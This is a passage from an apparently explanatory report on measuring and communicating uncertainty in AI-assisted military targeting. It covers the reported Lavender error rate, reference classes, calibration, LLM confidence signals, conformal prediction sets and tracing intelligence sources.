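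The 10 percent figure could not plausibly have been a false positive rate. Lavender reportedly rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and wrongly flagging 10 percent of the non-fighters among them would have produced roughly 200,000 names. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, the false positive rate was under 0.2 percent. An official could truthfully quote that much smaller number even though the list would still contain the same 3,700 wrong names.

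The check would also have left the error rate quite uncertain. If it found 30 errors among 300 people, the 95 percent interval would run from about 7 to 14 percent, or from roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000. It could not show how many real fighters the system missed, because the sample included only people on the list.

A bigger problem is that Abraham's account is unclear about what counted as an error. He describes the sample as a check on whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but later writes that the 10 percent were not members of its military wing. These are different standards, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted a police officer as a correct result, the share of flagged people who weren't fighters could have been well above 10 percent. One source said the training data included employees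 of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

The threshold also changed. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number changed all the time and peaked at 37,000. The 10 percent error rate therefore may not apply to the 37,000 names. If 10 percent of a list of 20,000 names were wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names of which 30 percent were wrong, about 19 percent of the whole list would be wrong.

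A false discovery rate of 10 percent would be impressive for screening a whole population. If, for illustration, 40,000 of the 2.3 million residents were fighters, the base rate would be 1.7 percent, and with a likelihood ratio of 18 only about 24 percent of the flags would be right. Getting 90 percent right would take a likelihood ratio of about 500. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that requiring more suspicious traits before flagging someone cuts false positives quickly, but that a strict enough rule also starts to miss real targets, which offsets some of the gain. Israeli intelligence may have had data good enough to reach 90 percent. Or the checkers may have used a broad definition of a Hamas operative, or relied on the same records as the software and so repeated its mistakes.

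The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the whole account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer IDF statement (2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must identify every target and cannot do so solely because a person is in the database. Abraham's sources, however, said that the check on supposed junior militants took about 20 seconds and was mainly to confirm that the target was male.

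Outside assessments have not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) says Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups, which contradicts the military's description. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute continued in September 2026, when the German news site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a legal analysis that found that Lavender violated the laws of war.

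Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the IDF has not released the sample or the rules for counting errors, so the 10 percent is best treated as a reported internal estimate. The IDF's statements give no other error rate. Even if Lavender is only a database, an analyst who consults it needs to know how often its entries are wrong.

Specialists mix up the two rates too. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the reported system as a legal illustration without assuming that the report is accurate. Wolf defines the rate of false positives in the standard way, as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets. But in the numerical examples, Wolf counts errors among the people classified as targets. In one example, half of all real targets show every suspicious feature, and a person who shows every feature has a 99 percent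 probability of being a target. Wolf puts the rate of false positives there at 1 in 100.

Under Wolf's own definition, a rate of 1 in 100 would make the system's flags much less reliable. In a population of 10,000 that includes 100 real targets, the system would flag 50 targets and 99 non-targets, so a flagged person would be a real target only about 34 percent of the time. The slip doesn't undermine Wolf's legal argument about precautions, but a commander who sets a maximum "false positive rate" on a lawyer's advice should find out which rate the lawyer means.

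### One output, many groups

Bayes' rule requires a base rate and error rates for similar cases, but any one event belongs to many classes of similar cases, and these give different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), called this the problem of the reference class in 1949.

Suppose the unit in the well-studied valley breaks down its 300 checked alerts:

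| Group of alerts | Checked | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley | 300 | 200 | 67% | 61–72% |
| In snow | 30 | 12 | 40% | 23–59% |
| On the northern road | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
| On the northern road in snow | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1–99% |

A new alert on the northern road in snow belongs to all four groups, but the group that fits it best has only two cases, too few to be any use as a guide. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes the general problem that nobody can take account of everything known about a case, because too few examples would match it.

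Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out alerts from the northern road in snow, since there are only two cases, but it doesn't help choose between the class for snow and the class for the road. Snow lowers the odds that an alert is right, and the road raises them. One option is to combine the two effects. Across the whole valley, the odds that an alert is right are 2 to 1. Snow cuts those odds to a third, and the northern road multiplies them by 4.5. If the two effects are independent, the odds for this alert are 2 × (1/3) × 4.5 = 3, a probability of 75 percent. This estimate uses all the data, but it assumes independence, and two cases are too few to test that.

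The philosopher Alan Hájek separated two questions in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). The metaphysical question is which of these numbers, if any, is the true probability that this alert is right. Hájek answered that there isn't a single true probability, because every probability is conditional on something, so 40 percent "given snow" and 90 percent "given the northern road" can both be correct. The epistemic question is which number someone should act on, and Hájek conceded that it remains open. He also argued that the problem, which people often treat as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency, arises in some form in every major interpretation of probability, as *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) recounts.

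The statistician Philip Dawid reached a similar position by a different argument. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) contrasts two ways of interpreting a probability for a single case. One starts with groups and tries to work down to the individual, which he concludes cannot be done in a fully satisfactory way. One of his examples is Barack Obama's remark that the intelligence before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden was "a 55/45 situation". There was no large set of similar compounds from which to calculate how often bin Laden was present.

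The other approach starts with the individual forecasts and checks whether they match what happens in groups. Dawid finds that this gives each case an essentially unique probability, but only relative to a given body of information. Two officers could therefore give different probabilities for the same vehicle without either making a mistake, if one knows about the snow and the other doesn't. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic" as a philosophical concept but can be useful in practice.

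A commander who has to decide quickly can accept all this and still use the group rates. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains that they are informative because a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. If a commander acts on 100 alerts from a group that is right 67 percent of the time, about 33 of those actions will be mistakes, whatever individual probability really is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models.

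I think the practical reply is right as far as it goes.

The average for a well-chosen group of similar outputs is still the best guide available, and without it the commander would have to guess. But the average doesn't show which outputs in the group are wrong. The vehicle on the road already is or isn't a launcher, and the 67 percent figure describes how much the officer knows about it. If an easy second look would distinguish launchers from lorries, the group rate is a reason to take that look.

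### Accuracy within many groups at once

Computer scientists can partly avoid the choice between groups by requiring a model's probabilities to be accurate for many groups at once. Ordinary calibration means that about 70 percent of the outputs to which a system assigns a 70 percent probability are right. A calibrated system can still be overconfident in snow if it is underconfident elsewhere. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. About 70 percent of the alerts given a 70 percent probability in snow should be right, and the same should hold on the northern road, at night and so on.

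In the basic method, engineers find a group for which the model's predictions are wrong on average, correct them, and repeat. Suppose a model starts by giving every alert in the valley a 67 percent probability of being right. Only 40 percent of the alerts in snow were right, so the engineers lower those predictions by 27 points. Predictions for the northern road now average 64 percent, but 90 percent of those alerts were right, so the engineers raise them by 26 points. An alert on the northern road in snow ends up at 66 percent. When the engineers recheck the snow group, its average prediction is about 42 percent, close enough to the observed 40 percent. Full multicalibration also splits each group by predicted probability, which takes more data.

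This process can't go on forever, because each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero. The squared error is the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Correcting a gap of size d in a group that makes up a share m of the cases reduces the average by m × d². The snow correction reduces it by 0.1 × 0.27², or about 0.007. The model started with an average squared error of about 0.22, so at most 31 corrections of that size are possible.

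The result isn't unique, though. The correction method gave the alert on the snowy northern road 66 percent, while the odds calculation gave it 75 percent, and two checked cases can't show which is better. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) notes that only infinite data would single out one multicalibrated model. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* argues that calibration within groups doesn't avoid the reference class problem, and that anyone who knew the right group for each case could look up its rate. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a model can still be badly wrong about one that nobody thought to include.

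Roth and colleagues propose a way to resolve the remaining disagreements. If two models often differ substantially, the method finds a large group of cases where the models' average predictions also differ. Checking a sample from that group against the ground truth must show that at least one model is wrong. The engineers correct that model and repeat the comparison until the two agree on nearly every case. This makes the models more accurate, but their agreement doesn't prove that both are right. The guarantee also applies only to cases from the same source as the checked ones, a serious restriction in war.

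The models will still disagree on some cases. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these extra time and expert attention, which is feasible if they are rare. They also suggest using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person concerned. For a system that estimates how likely someone is to be a fighter, that would mean using the lower of the two probabilities.

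## Confidence scores, intervals and prediction sets for single outputs

A confidence score, unlike a group rate, varies from one alert to the next. It could therefore show an officer which of two alerts in the same valley deserves more weight, and testers can measure whether it does.

### Why a score isn't automatically a probability

A detector that chooses among several labels produces one raw number for each label. The softmax formula, which extends the one-label formula given earlier, turns these numbers into scores:

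s_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the raw numbers for one vehicle are 3 for "launcher", 1 for "tanker" and 0 for "crane". The scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, such scores always add up to 1, even if the vehicle is a decoy and "decoy" isn't on the list.

Confidence scores look like probabilities, but training can push them too close to 0 or 1. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise the average of −ln(s), where s is the score for the correct label. This penalty is 0.105 when s is 0.9 and 0.010 when s is 0.99. Even after the classifier labels nearly all the training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the average by making the raw numbers behind the scores more extreme. The classifier will still make mistakes on new pictures, but with higher scores attached to them.

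*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found overconfidence in the image classifiers of the time. A small network of a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A much deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers by then were among the best calibrated. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a detector's calibration from its age or accuracy, and needs a test.

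Scores also reflect the mix of cases in training. If half the training pictures showed launchers, a score of 0.82 might be right for that mix. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 4 percent, using the odds form of Bayes' rule.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

In a calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. To check this, testers take outputs for which they know the ground truth, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 launcher alerts:

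| Score | Alerts | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50% | 5 points |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 55% | 10 points |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 70% | 15 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of detections that were correct against the average score, for each group of detections with similar scores. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. This detector's points all lie below it, so the detector is overconfident, and an officer should read a score of 0.95 as about an 80 percent chance that the detection is correct.

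Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in group b − average score in group b|

The average gap between confidence and accuracy for this detector is 13.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers of high-risk applications may also want to minimise the largest gap in any group, since an average can hide a serious problem at the scores that people act on.

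The calibration error depends on how the testers group the alerts. Simeone (2026) stresses this flaw in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If the testers put all the alerts in one group, overconfidence at high scores could cancel out underconfidence at low ones. Very small groups can instead make the error look too large. With only ten alerts in each of the five groups, a perfectly calibrated detector would typically show an error of about 10 points by chance.

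Maven's public accuracy figures don't show whether its confidence scores are calibrated. If the testers kept the score for each object, they could draw a reliability diagram from the same data with almost no extra work.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the detector. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective, adjusts a single number, T:

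1. Run the finished detector on labelled cases that it didn't see in training, and save the raw numbers z.
2. Choose a value of T, divide every raw number by it, and recalculate the scores.
3. Calculate the average of −ln(s) for the correct labels.
4. Repeat with other values of T, and keep the one that gives the lowest average.
5. Divide the raw numbers for all new cases by this T before calculating their scores.

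A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. For the vehicle with raw numbers 3, 1 and 0, a T of 2 changes the scores from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. "Launcher" stays the top label at any T, so the correction doesn't change the detector's accuracy.

Guo and colleagues ran one test on small photographs in 100 categories, where temperature scaling cut a network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the original error to 25.5 percent, because it fitted the quirks of the small set of labelled cases.

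The unit also has to adjust its alert threshold. For a detector with a single "launcher" score, a T of 2 turns an old score of 0.8 into 0.67. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the detector will stop flagging many vehicles it used to flag. Because the same T applies to every picture, it can't correct a detector that is overconfident in snow and underconfident in sunshine.

### Calibrated but useless

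Suppose 1 percent of the vehicles on a road are launchers, and a system gives every vehicle a 1 percent probability of being one. Its scores are calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but they are useless for choosing which vehicle to look at. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would be calibrated, but it would give right and wrong answers the same confidence.

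A score therefore also needs to separate launchers from other vehicles. A common measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen launcher scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle of another kind. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. In the first example, the two launchers scored 0.97 and 0.55, and the other three vehicles scored 0.82, 0.74 and 0.31. The launcher scores higher in four of the six possible pairings of a launcher with another vehicle, so the AUROC is 0.67.

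The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing them all by ten would ruin their calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, so a test report should give both calibration and AUROC. The Brier score, the average squared error described earlier, reflects both the calibration and the order of the scores, and lower values are better.

Calibration has a practical benefit even when separation is poor. Simeone proves that someone who sees only a calibrated probability, and acts as if it were the true one, does as well on average as anyone could with that information alone. They can also correctly predict their average performance. Neither result guarantees a good outcome in any particular case.

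### Three ways to get a confidence figure from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The first kind of confidence figure combines these probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. This measures how probable the wording was, so it can be low when a model divides its probability between two names for the same thing, such as "launcher" and "missile vehicle", even if it would give one or the other every time.

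Users can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "80 percent sure", or run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such signals aren't interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all three on nine open models of modest size, using mathematics problems and factual questions:

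| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7 points | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 points | 0.635 |
| Agreement across 100 further runs | 9.0 points | 0.836 |

Agreement was clearly the best of the three. Its calibration error was 3.7 points on mathematics and 14.4 points on factual questions, where stated confidence was off by 40 points.

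Running every question 100 times takes a lot of computing, so Zollo and colleagues also tested a shortcut. They ran each of a few hundred practice questions more than once, usually twice, and trained a small program to predict from one response whether another run would agree. In use, the model answers each question only once. With two runs per practice question, the calibration error was 8.3 points, but the AUROC fell to 0.685. The method doesn't require known answers, which makes it attractive for intelligence work, where ground truth is scarce. However, it predicts only whether the model would repeat its answer, and models can repeat a mistake, as those in *HumanSightBench* did.

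Larger models can do better at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, and five models did worse than guessing this way. All 15 have newer successors, so the ranking matters less than the spread of scores.

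One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right 83 percent of the time against the volunteer's 70.5. If each had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. By varying their confidence between questions, the volunteer cut that error in half, while Gemini cut its own by a little over a quarter. So the volunteer was better at knowing which answers to doubt, although one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

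Hedging words may indicate how reliable an answer is better than a stated number does. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and had a separate model score phrases such as "probably" and "might" in the answers. These scores were better calibrated than token probabilities or stated numbers, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the separation in small models was accidental, because these models often ignored the instructions and the judging model scored such responses, many of which were wrong, as very uncertain.

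Comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence depend heavily on the method. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept models' answers fixed and changed only the text placed before them when calculating token probabilities. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average AUROC for token probabilities was 0.568 when only the question preceded the answer and 0.757 when the prompt that originally produced the answer did. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. A vendor could therefore truthfully present either signal as the better one, so a buyer should ask for results obtained with the exact prompts that the military tool uses.

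All these tests use questions with a single short correct answer. A confidence figure for a two-page intelligence summary means little until someone defines what would make the summary wrong. A separate figure for each factual claim would be easier to test.

### Letting the system decline

A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence is below a set level. In the invented test of 1,000 alerts, the detector was right 68.5 percent of the time. If it declined every case below 0.8, it would label 600 vehicles and be right about 77 percent of the time. With a cutoff of 0.9, it would label 400 and be right 80 percent of the time. Abstention improves accuracy only if right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, declining the answers with the lowest stated confidence improved accuracy only slowly, and the gain then levelled off.

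Accuracy measured only on the cases a system answers can make the system look better than it is. A detector that answers only when a launcher is in plain view may be right 99 percent of the time but almost never help. Because leaving out refusals would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence. A military test should report the share of cases declined, preferably by condition, since nearly all of them may come from night flights.

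If the software abstains from labelling a vehicle and draws no box around it, the officer can't distinguish "unclear" from "nothing there". Simeone treats abstention as handing the decision to someone else, such as a human operator, but that works only if the operator can see the case and has time to review it.

### What an interval means for one output

An interval suits an output that is a quantity. A system might report that a launcher is within 35 metres of a set of coordinates, or that a convoy has 8 to 12 vehicles. Someone can later check whether the true position or number was inside the range. If the system gives 90 percent intervals, about nine in ten should contain the true value.

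The claim "this vehicle is a launcher" is either true or false, so an interval cannot give a range of possible answers. It can describe only the uncertainty about the probability that the claim is true. For example, the 67 percent rate in the well-studied valley has an interval of 61 to 72 percent, which shows how precisely the unit has measured that rate.

Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this distinction in assessing offenders' risk of violence. In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke examined two checklists that sort offenders into risk groups, and calculated an interval for the rate of violence in each group. They then put a sample size of one into the same formula to get a "margin of error" for an individual. The resulting intervals were so wide that Hart and his colleagues judged the risk estimates almost meaningless for individuals.

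For the valley, the same method uses Wilson's formula to turn a rate of 67 percent and a sample size of one into an interval of 10 to 98 percent. The interval would be the same if the unit had checked 300,000 alerts instead of 300, because the calculation doesn't use the real sample size.

In a 2015 paper, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied that the argument was seriously mistaken. They were right about the calculation. The sample size in Wilson's formula is the number of cases behind the measured rate, and a sample of one could only have produced a rate of 0 or 100 percent, so the wide interval doesn't describe the individual.

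Hart, Michie and Cooke still identified a real difficulty, which is that the rate for a group doesn't settle how likely a single alert is to be right. If 67 percent of the alerts in a valley are right, each alert may have a 67 percent chance of being right, or two-thirds may come from a type of vehicle that the detector always gets right and one-third from a type that it always gets wrong. Checking more alerts would narrow the interval for the group in both cases without showing which case applies. To find out, the unit would need information that distinguishes the alerts, such as a sharper picture or the type of road.

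### Prediction sets from 99 past cases

A detector can also give a list of labels, such as "launcher or tanker". A prediction set is a list built so that it contains the right label in a stated share of cases. Split conformal prediction is a simple way to build one from any classifier. For 90 percent coverage with 99 labelled cases:

1. Train the classifier, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take 99 labelled cases that played no part in training. For each one, calculate 1 minus the score the classifier gave to the true label. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
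3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new vehicle, list every label for which 1 minus the score is no more than q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.15. For the vehicle with scores of 0.63 for "launcher", 0.23 for "tanker" and 0.14 for "crane", the set is "launcher or tanker".

The new vehicle brings the number of cases to 100. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 99, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, from smallest to largest. The set contains the true label whenever that result is among the 90 smallest, which happens 90 percent of the time (slightly more if there are ties). With n labelled cases, engineers use the result in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.

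The method also works for quantities. If step 2 uses the distance between the reported and true position, and the 90th smallest distance is 35 metres, a circle of radius 35 metres around each new position will contain the target 90 percent of the time.

This argument doesn't require the classifier to be good or its scores to be calibrated, though a bad classifier will produce long lists. The method needs exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same stream of vehicles meet this condition. It generally fails if 99 frames come from one flight and the new vehicle from another, or if the enemy changed its camouflage after the earlier cases were collected.

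The 90 percent is also an average over many possible sets of 99 cases. For any one set, the long-run coverage is usually between 83 and 95 percent. Using more cases narrows this range.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

Suppose a method's prediction sets contain the right label 98 percent of the time by day and 58 percent of the time at night. If a fifth of the cases are at night, the average is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90 percent. The method meets a 90 percent guarantee, but an officer on the night shift gets a set that omits the right label in more than four cases out of ten.

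Engineers can fix this problem by running the procedure separately for day and night, with enough labelled cases for each. But they can't divide the cases finely enough to give each vehicle its own guarantee, because the method needs at least nine cases in a group for 90 percent coverage. The group of alerts from the northern road in snow had only two, so the method could guarantee that coverage only by including every possible label in the set.

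Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about where the data come from, no method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual case and still give useful sets. For a quantity such as a position, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide on average. This is because a detailed picture almost never occurs twice, so one can use past cases to judge how the classifier performs on this exact picture only by assuming that similar pictures produce similar errors. That assumption about the battlefield is often reasonable, but the method can't check it.

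The average can also mislead because officers react to the content of a set. Suppose 600 of 1,000 vehicles get a set with a single label, which is right for 504 of them, or 84 percent. The other 400 get sets of three labels, which include the right one for 396, or 99 percent. Overall coverage is 90 percent, but people are most likely to act on the single-label sets, which look the most certain and are wrong 16 percent of the time. Testers should therefore report how often sets of each size contain the right label.

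Simeone shows how a cautious commander could use a prediction set by choosing the action with the best worst-case result across the set. If the set is "launcher or tanker", the commander would judge a strike by what would happen if the vehicle were a tanker. If coverage is 90 percent for the case at hand, the probability that the result will be at least as good as that worst case is at least 90 percent. If coverage is 90 percent only on average across cases, this guarantee also holds only on average.

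### Reporting ignorance separately from probability

A probability of 50 percent can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) distinguishes these cases with the transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets introduced in 1990. The model can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. With no evidence about an aircraft, ordinary probability might give "hostile" and "civilian" 50 percent each, while the belief model would give 100 percent to "hostile or civilian" and nothing to either one alone.

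In Farrell's example, the tracks of two aircraft cross on a radar display. Before they cross, the first aircraft is 90 percent likely to be hostile and the second 90 percent likely to be civilian. Afterwards, the operator no longer knows which is which. The model's "or" rule then gives each track a belief of 9 percent for "hostile", 9 percent for "civilian" and 82 percent for "one or the other". If a sensor later supports "civilian" for one track with 90 percent belief, combining this with the earlier evidence raises that track's belief for "civilian" to 90 percent.

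Ordinary probability gives the same final numbers as the belief model, 50 percent after the crossing and 90 percent after the new sighting. The belief model's advantage is that the operator can tell from the 82 percent that the identification is weak because the tracks are mixed up, and that a new look could resolve this.

The model can also assign belief to "none of the above". Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about two doctors, which also applies to sensors. One sensor gives 99 percent to "fighter" and 1 percent to "missile", while another gives 99 percent to "airliner" and 1 percent to "missile". Multiplying the probabilities gives "missile" 100 percent, because it is the only possibility that both sensors allow. The belief model gives "missile" 0.01 percent and assigns the other 99.99 percent to the possibility that the object isn't on the list.

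This is a fair warning about closed lists, such as the one behind a softmax score, but a weaker argument against ordinary probability. The absurd answer arises because each sensor gave exactly zero probability to the label the other rated most likely. If each had given that label 0.1 percent, "fighter" and "airliner" would come out at about 48 percent each and "missile" at about 5 percent. An analyst could also add "something else" to the list.

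The belief model has its own problem when used for decisions, because the standard conversion into probabilities splits each shared belief equally among the possibilities it covers and discards the belief in "none of the above". In the sensor example, this turns the 0.01 percent for "missile" back into 100 percent. A display that shows only the converted figure would therefore hide the warning that justified using the model.

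### Words for probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem with words. In 1951, American analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic reports, now ties such terms to ranges:

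| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts can also state high, moderate or low confidence in a judgement, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning. The directive tells them not to put a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The confidence level is close to Keynes's idea of weight. An analyst could call a new alert "likely" to be right in both valleys described earlier, but have high confidence only in the valley with 300 checked alerts.

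The word "confidence" means different things in software and in intelligence reports. A detector's confidence of 0.67 is meant as a probability, while an analyst's "low confidence" describes the evidence behind a probability. An officer who reads 0.67 as "moderate confidence" has confused the two. An AI-written report that needs both should give a probability and then state separately how many comparable cases and sources support it.

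Language models add another difficulty because they can use words like "likely" without following any official table. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words much as people do but don't match human calibration. Researchers can convert a hedge into a number, for example by counting "I am not very sure" as 0.3, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such phrases aren't directly comparable from one answer to the next. A unit can test its own tool as a reliability diagram does, by collecting the checked claims that the tool called "likely" and counting how many were true. If only 40 percent were, the tool's "likely" corresponds to "unlikely" on the official scale.

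## Tracing an output back to its sources

Even when the claims a tool labels "likely" are right as often as they should be, any one of them can still be based on a ten-year-old report. An officer has to trace the claim back to its sources to find this out, and can do so only if the software and the people who fill its databases have recorded where the information came from.

### Following one nomination backwards

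Suppose the software recommends a strike on a vehicle parked beside a farm, and puts the chance that it is a launcher at 91 percent. The officer opens the entry and works backwards:

| Step | What the officer finds | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Launcher, 91 percent" | Exactly what the software is claiming |
| Fused record | Alerts from two detection systems and one informant's report | Whether the three items are independent |
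| Individual items | Two image files and a page of text | Whether each concerns this vehicle |
| Origin | Who or what collected each item, when and where | Its age and the reliability of its source |

The 91 percent comes from Bayes' rule. The base rate is 1 percent, each of the two alerts has a likelihood ratio of 18, and the software gives the informant's report a ratio of 3. The odds are therefore 18 × 18 × 3 to 99, or 972 to 99.

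The report turns out to be five weeks old. If half the launchers leave a given spot each day, a sighting that old is almost no evidence about what is parked there now. Its likelihood ratio drops to about 1, and the probability falls to 77 percent.

The use of a building can change over time. Suppose a database entry for a military building was 95 percent likely to be right when an analyst wrote it, and 3 percent of such buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years the entry is only about 70 percent likely to be right (0.95 × 0.97^10). A list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 300 mistakes, even though each entry was well founded when it was written.

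An informant's reliability limits how much a report can count. If there is a 10 percent chance that the informant would report a launcher regardless of what was there, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 (1 / 0.10), however clear the view was. A record of checked reports can justify a higher limit.

A recent report from an honest source may still not be about the object being assessed. "A launcher near the village" could refer to a different vehicle. The report would then support a higher base rate of launchers in the area but be weak evidence about the vehicle in question. In the Barisha strike, the detection was good evidence that a vehicle was present but hardly any evidence about who was in it.

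### Two alerts from one photograph

Without the informant's report, the 77 percent rests on two alerts. The officer opens the image files and finds that both alerts came from the same drone photograph, which two systems processed with the same model.

The likelihood ratio for the second alert has to take the first into account:

P(second alert | first alert, launcher) / P(second alert | first alert, not a launcher)

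The same model gives the same result on the same photograph, so once the first alert had appeared, the second was certain to follow whether or not the first was correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 1, and the second alert adds no evidence. The odds are 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 percent. The recommendation has gone from almost certain to probably wrong, although the camera and the detector both worked normally.

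Two different models analyzing the same photograph are only partly independent. Suppose the second model confirms 95 percent of the first one's correct alerts but also repeats half of its mistakes. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the probability that the alert is correct rises only to 26 percent. A unit can estimate the share of repeated mistakes by counting how many of one system's false alarms the other also flagged. A second photograph from the same drone a minute later may not help much either, since frames from one flight aren't independent trials. A different kind of sensor usually helps more.

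Copies of a report can be hard to recognise. An analyst may summarise the report, a clerk may enter the summary in a database, and a second system may import the entry. Each copy gets its own reference number and often a new date. The date that matters is when a person or sensor last observed the place, but a database may show only when someone last edited the entry.

### How intelligence agencies describe and grade sources

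American intelligence analysts work under a sourcing standard, Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Analytic reports must cite their sources in endnotes. Analysts should also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access to the information, its possible biases and its age. A further statement can summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identify those the main judgements depend on. A warning that three citations lead to one photograph would belong in that statement.

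The directive applies to finished analytic reports. A row in a target database or a box on a video feed may reach a commander without any such description.

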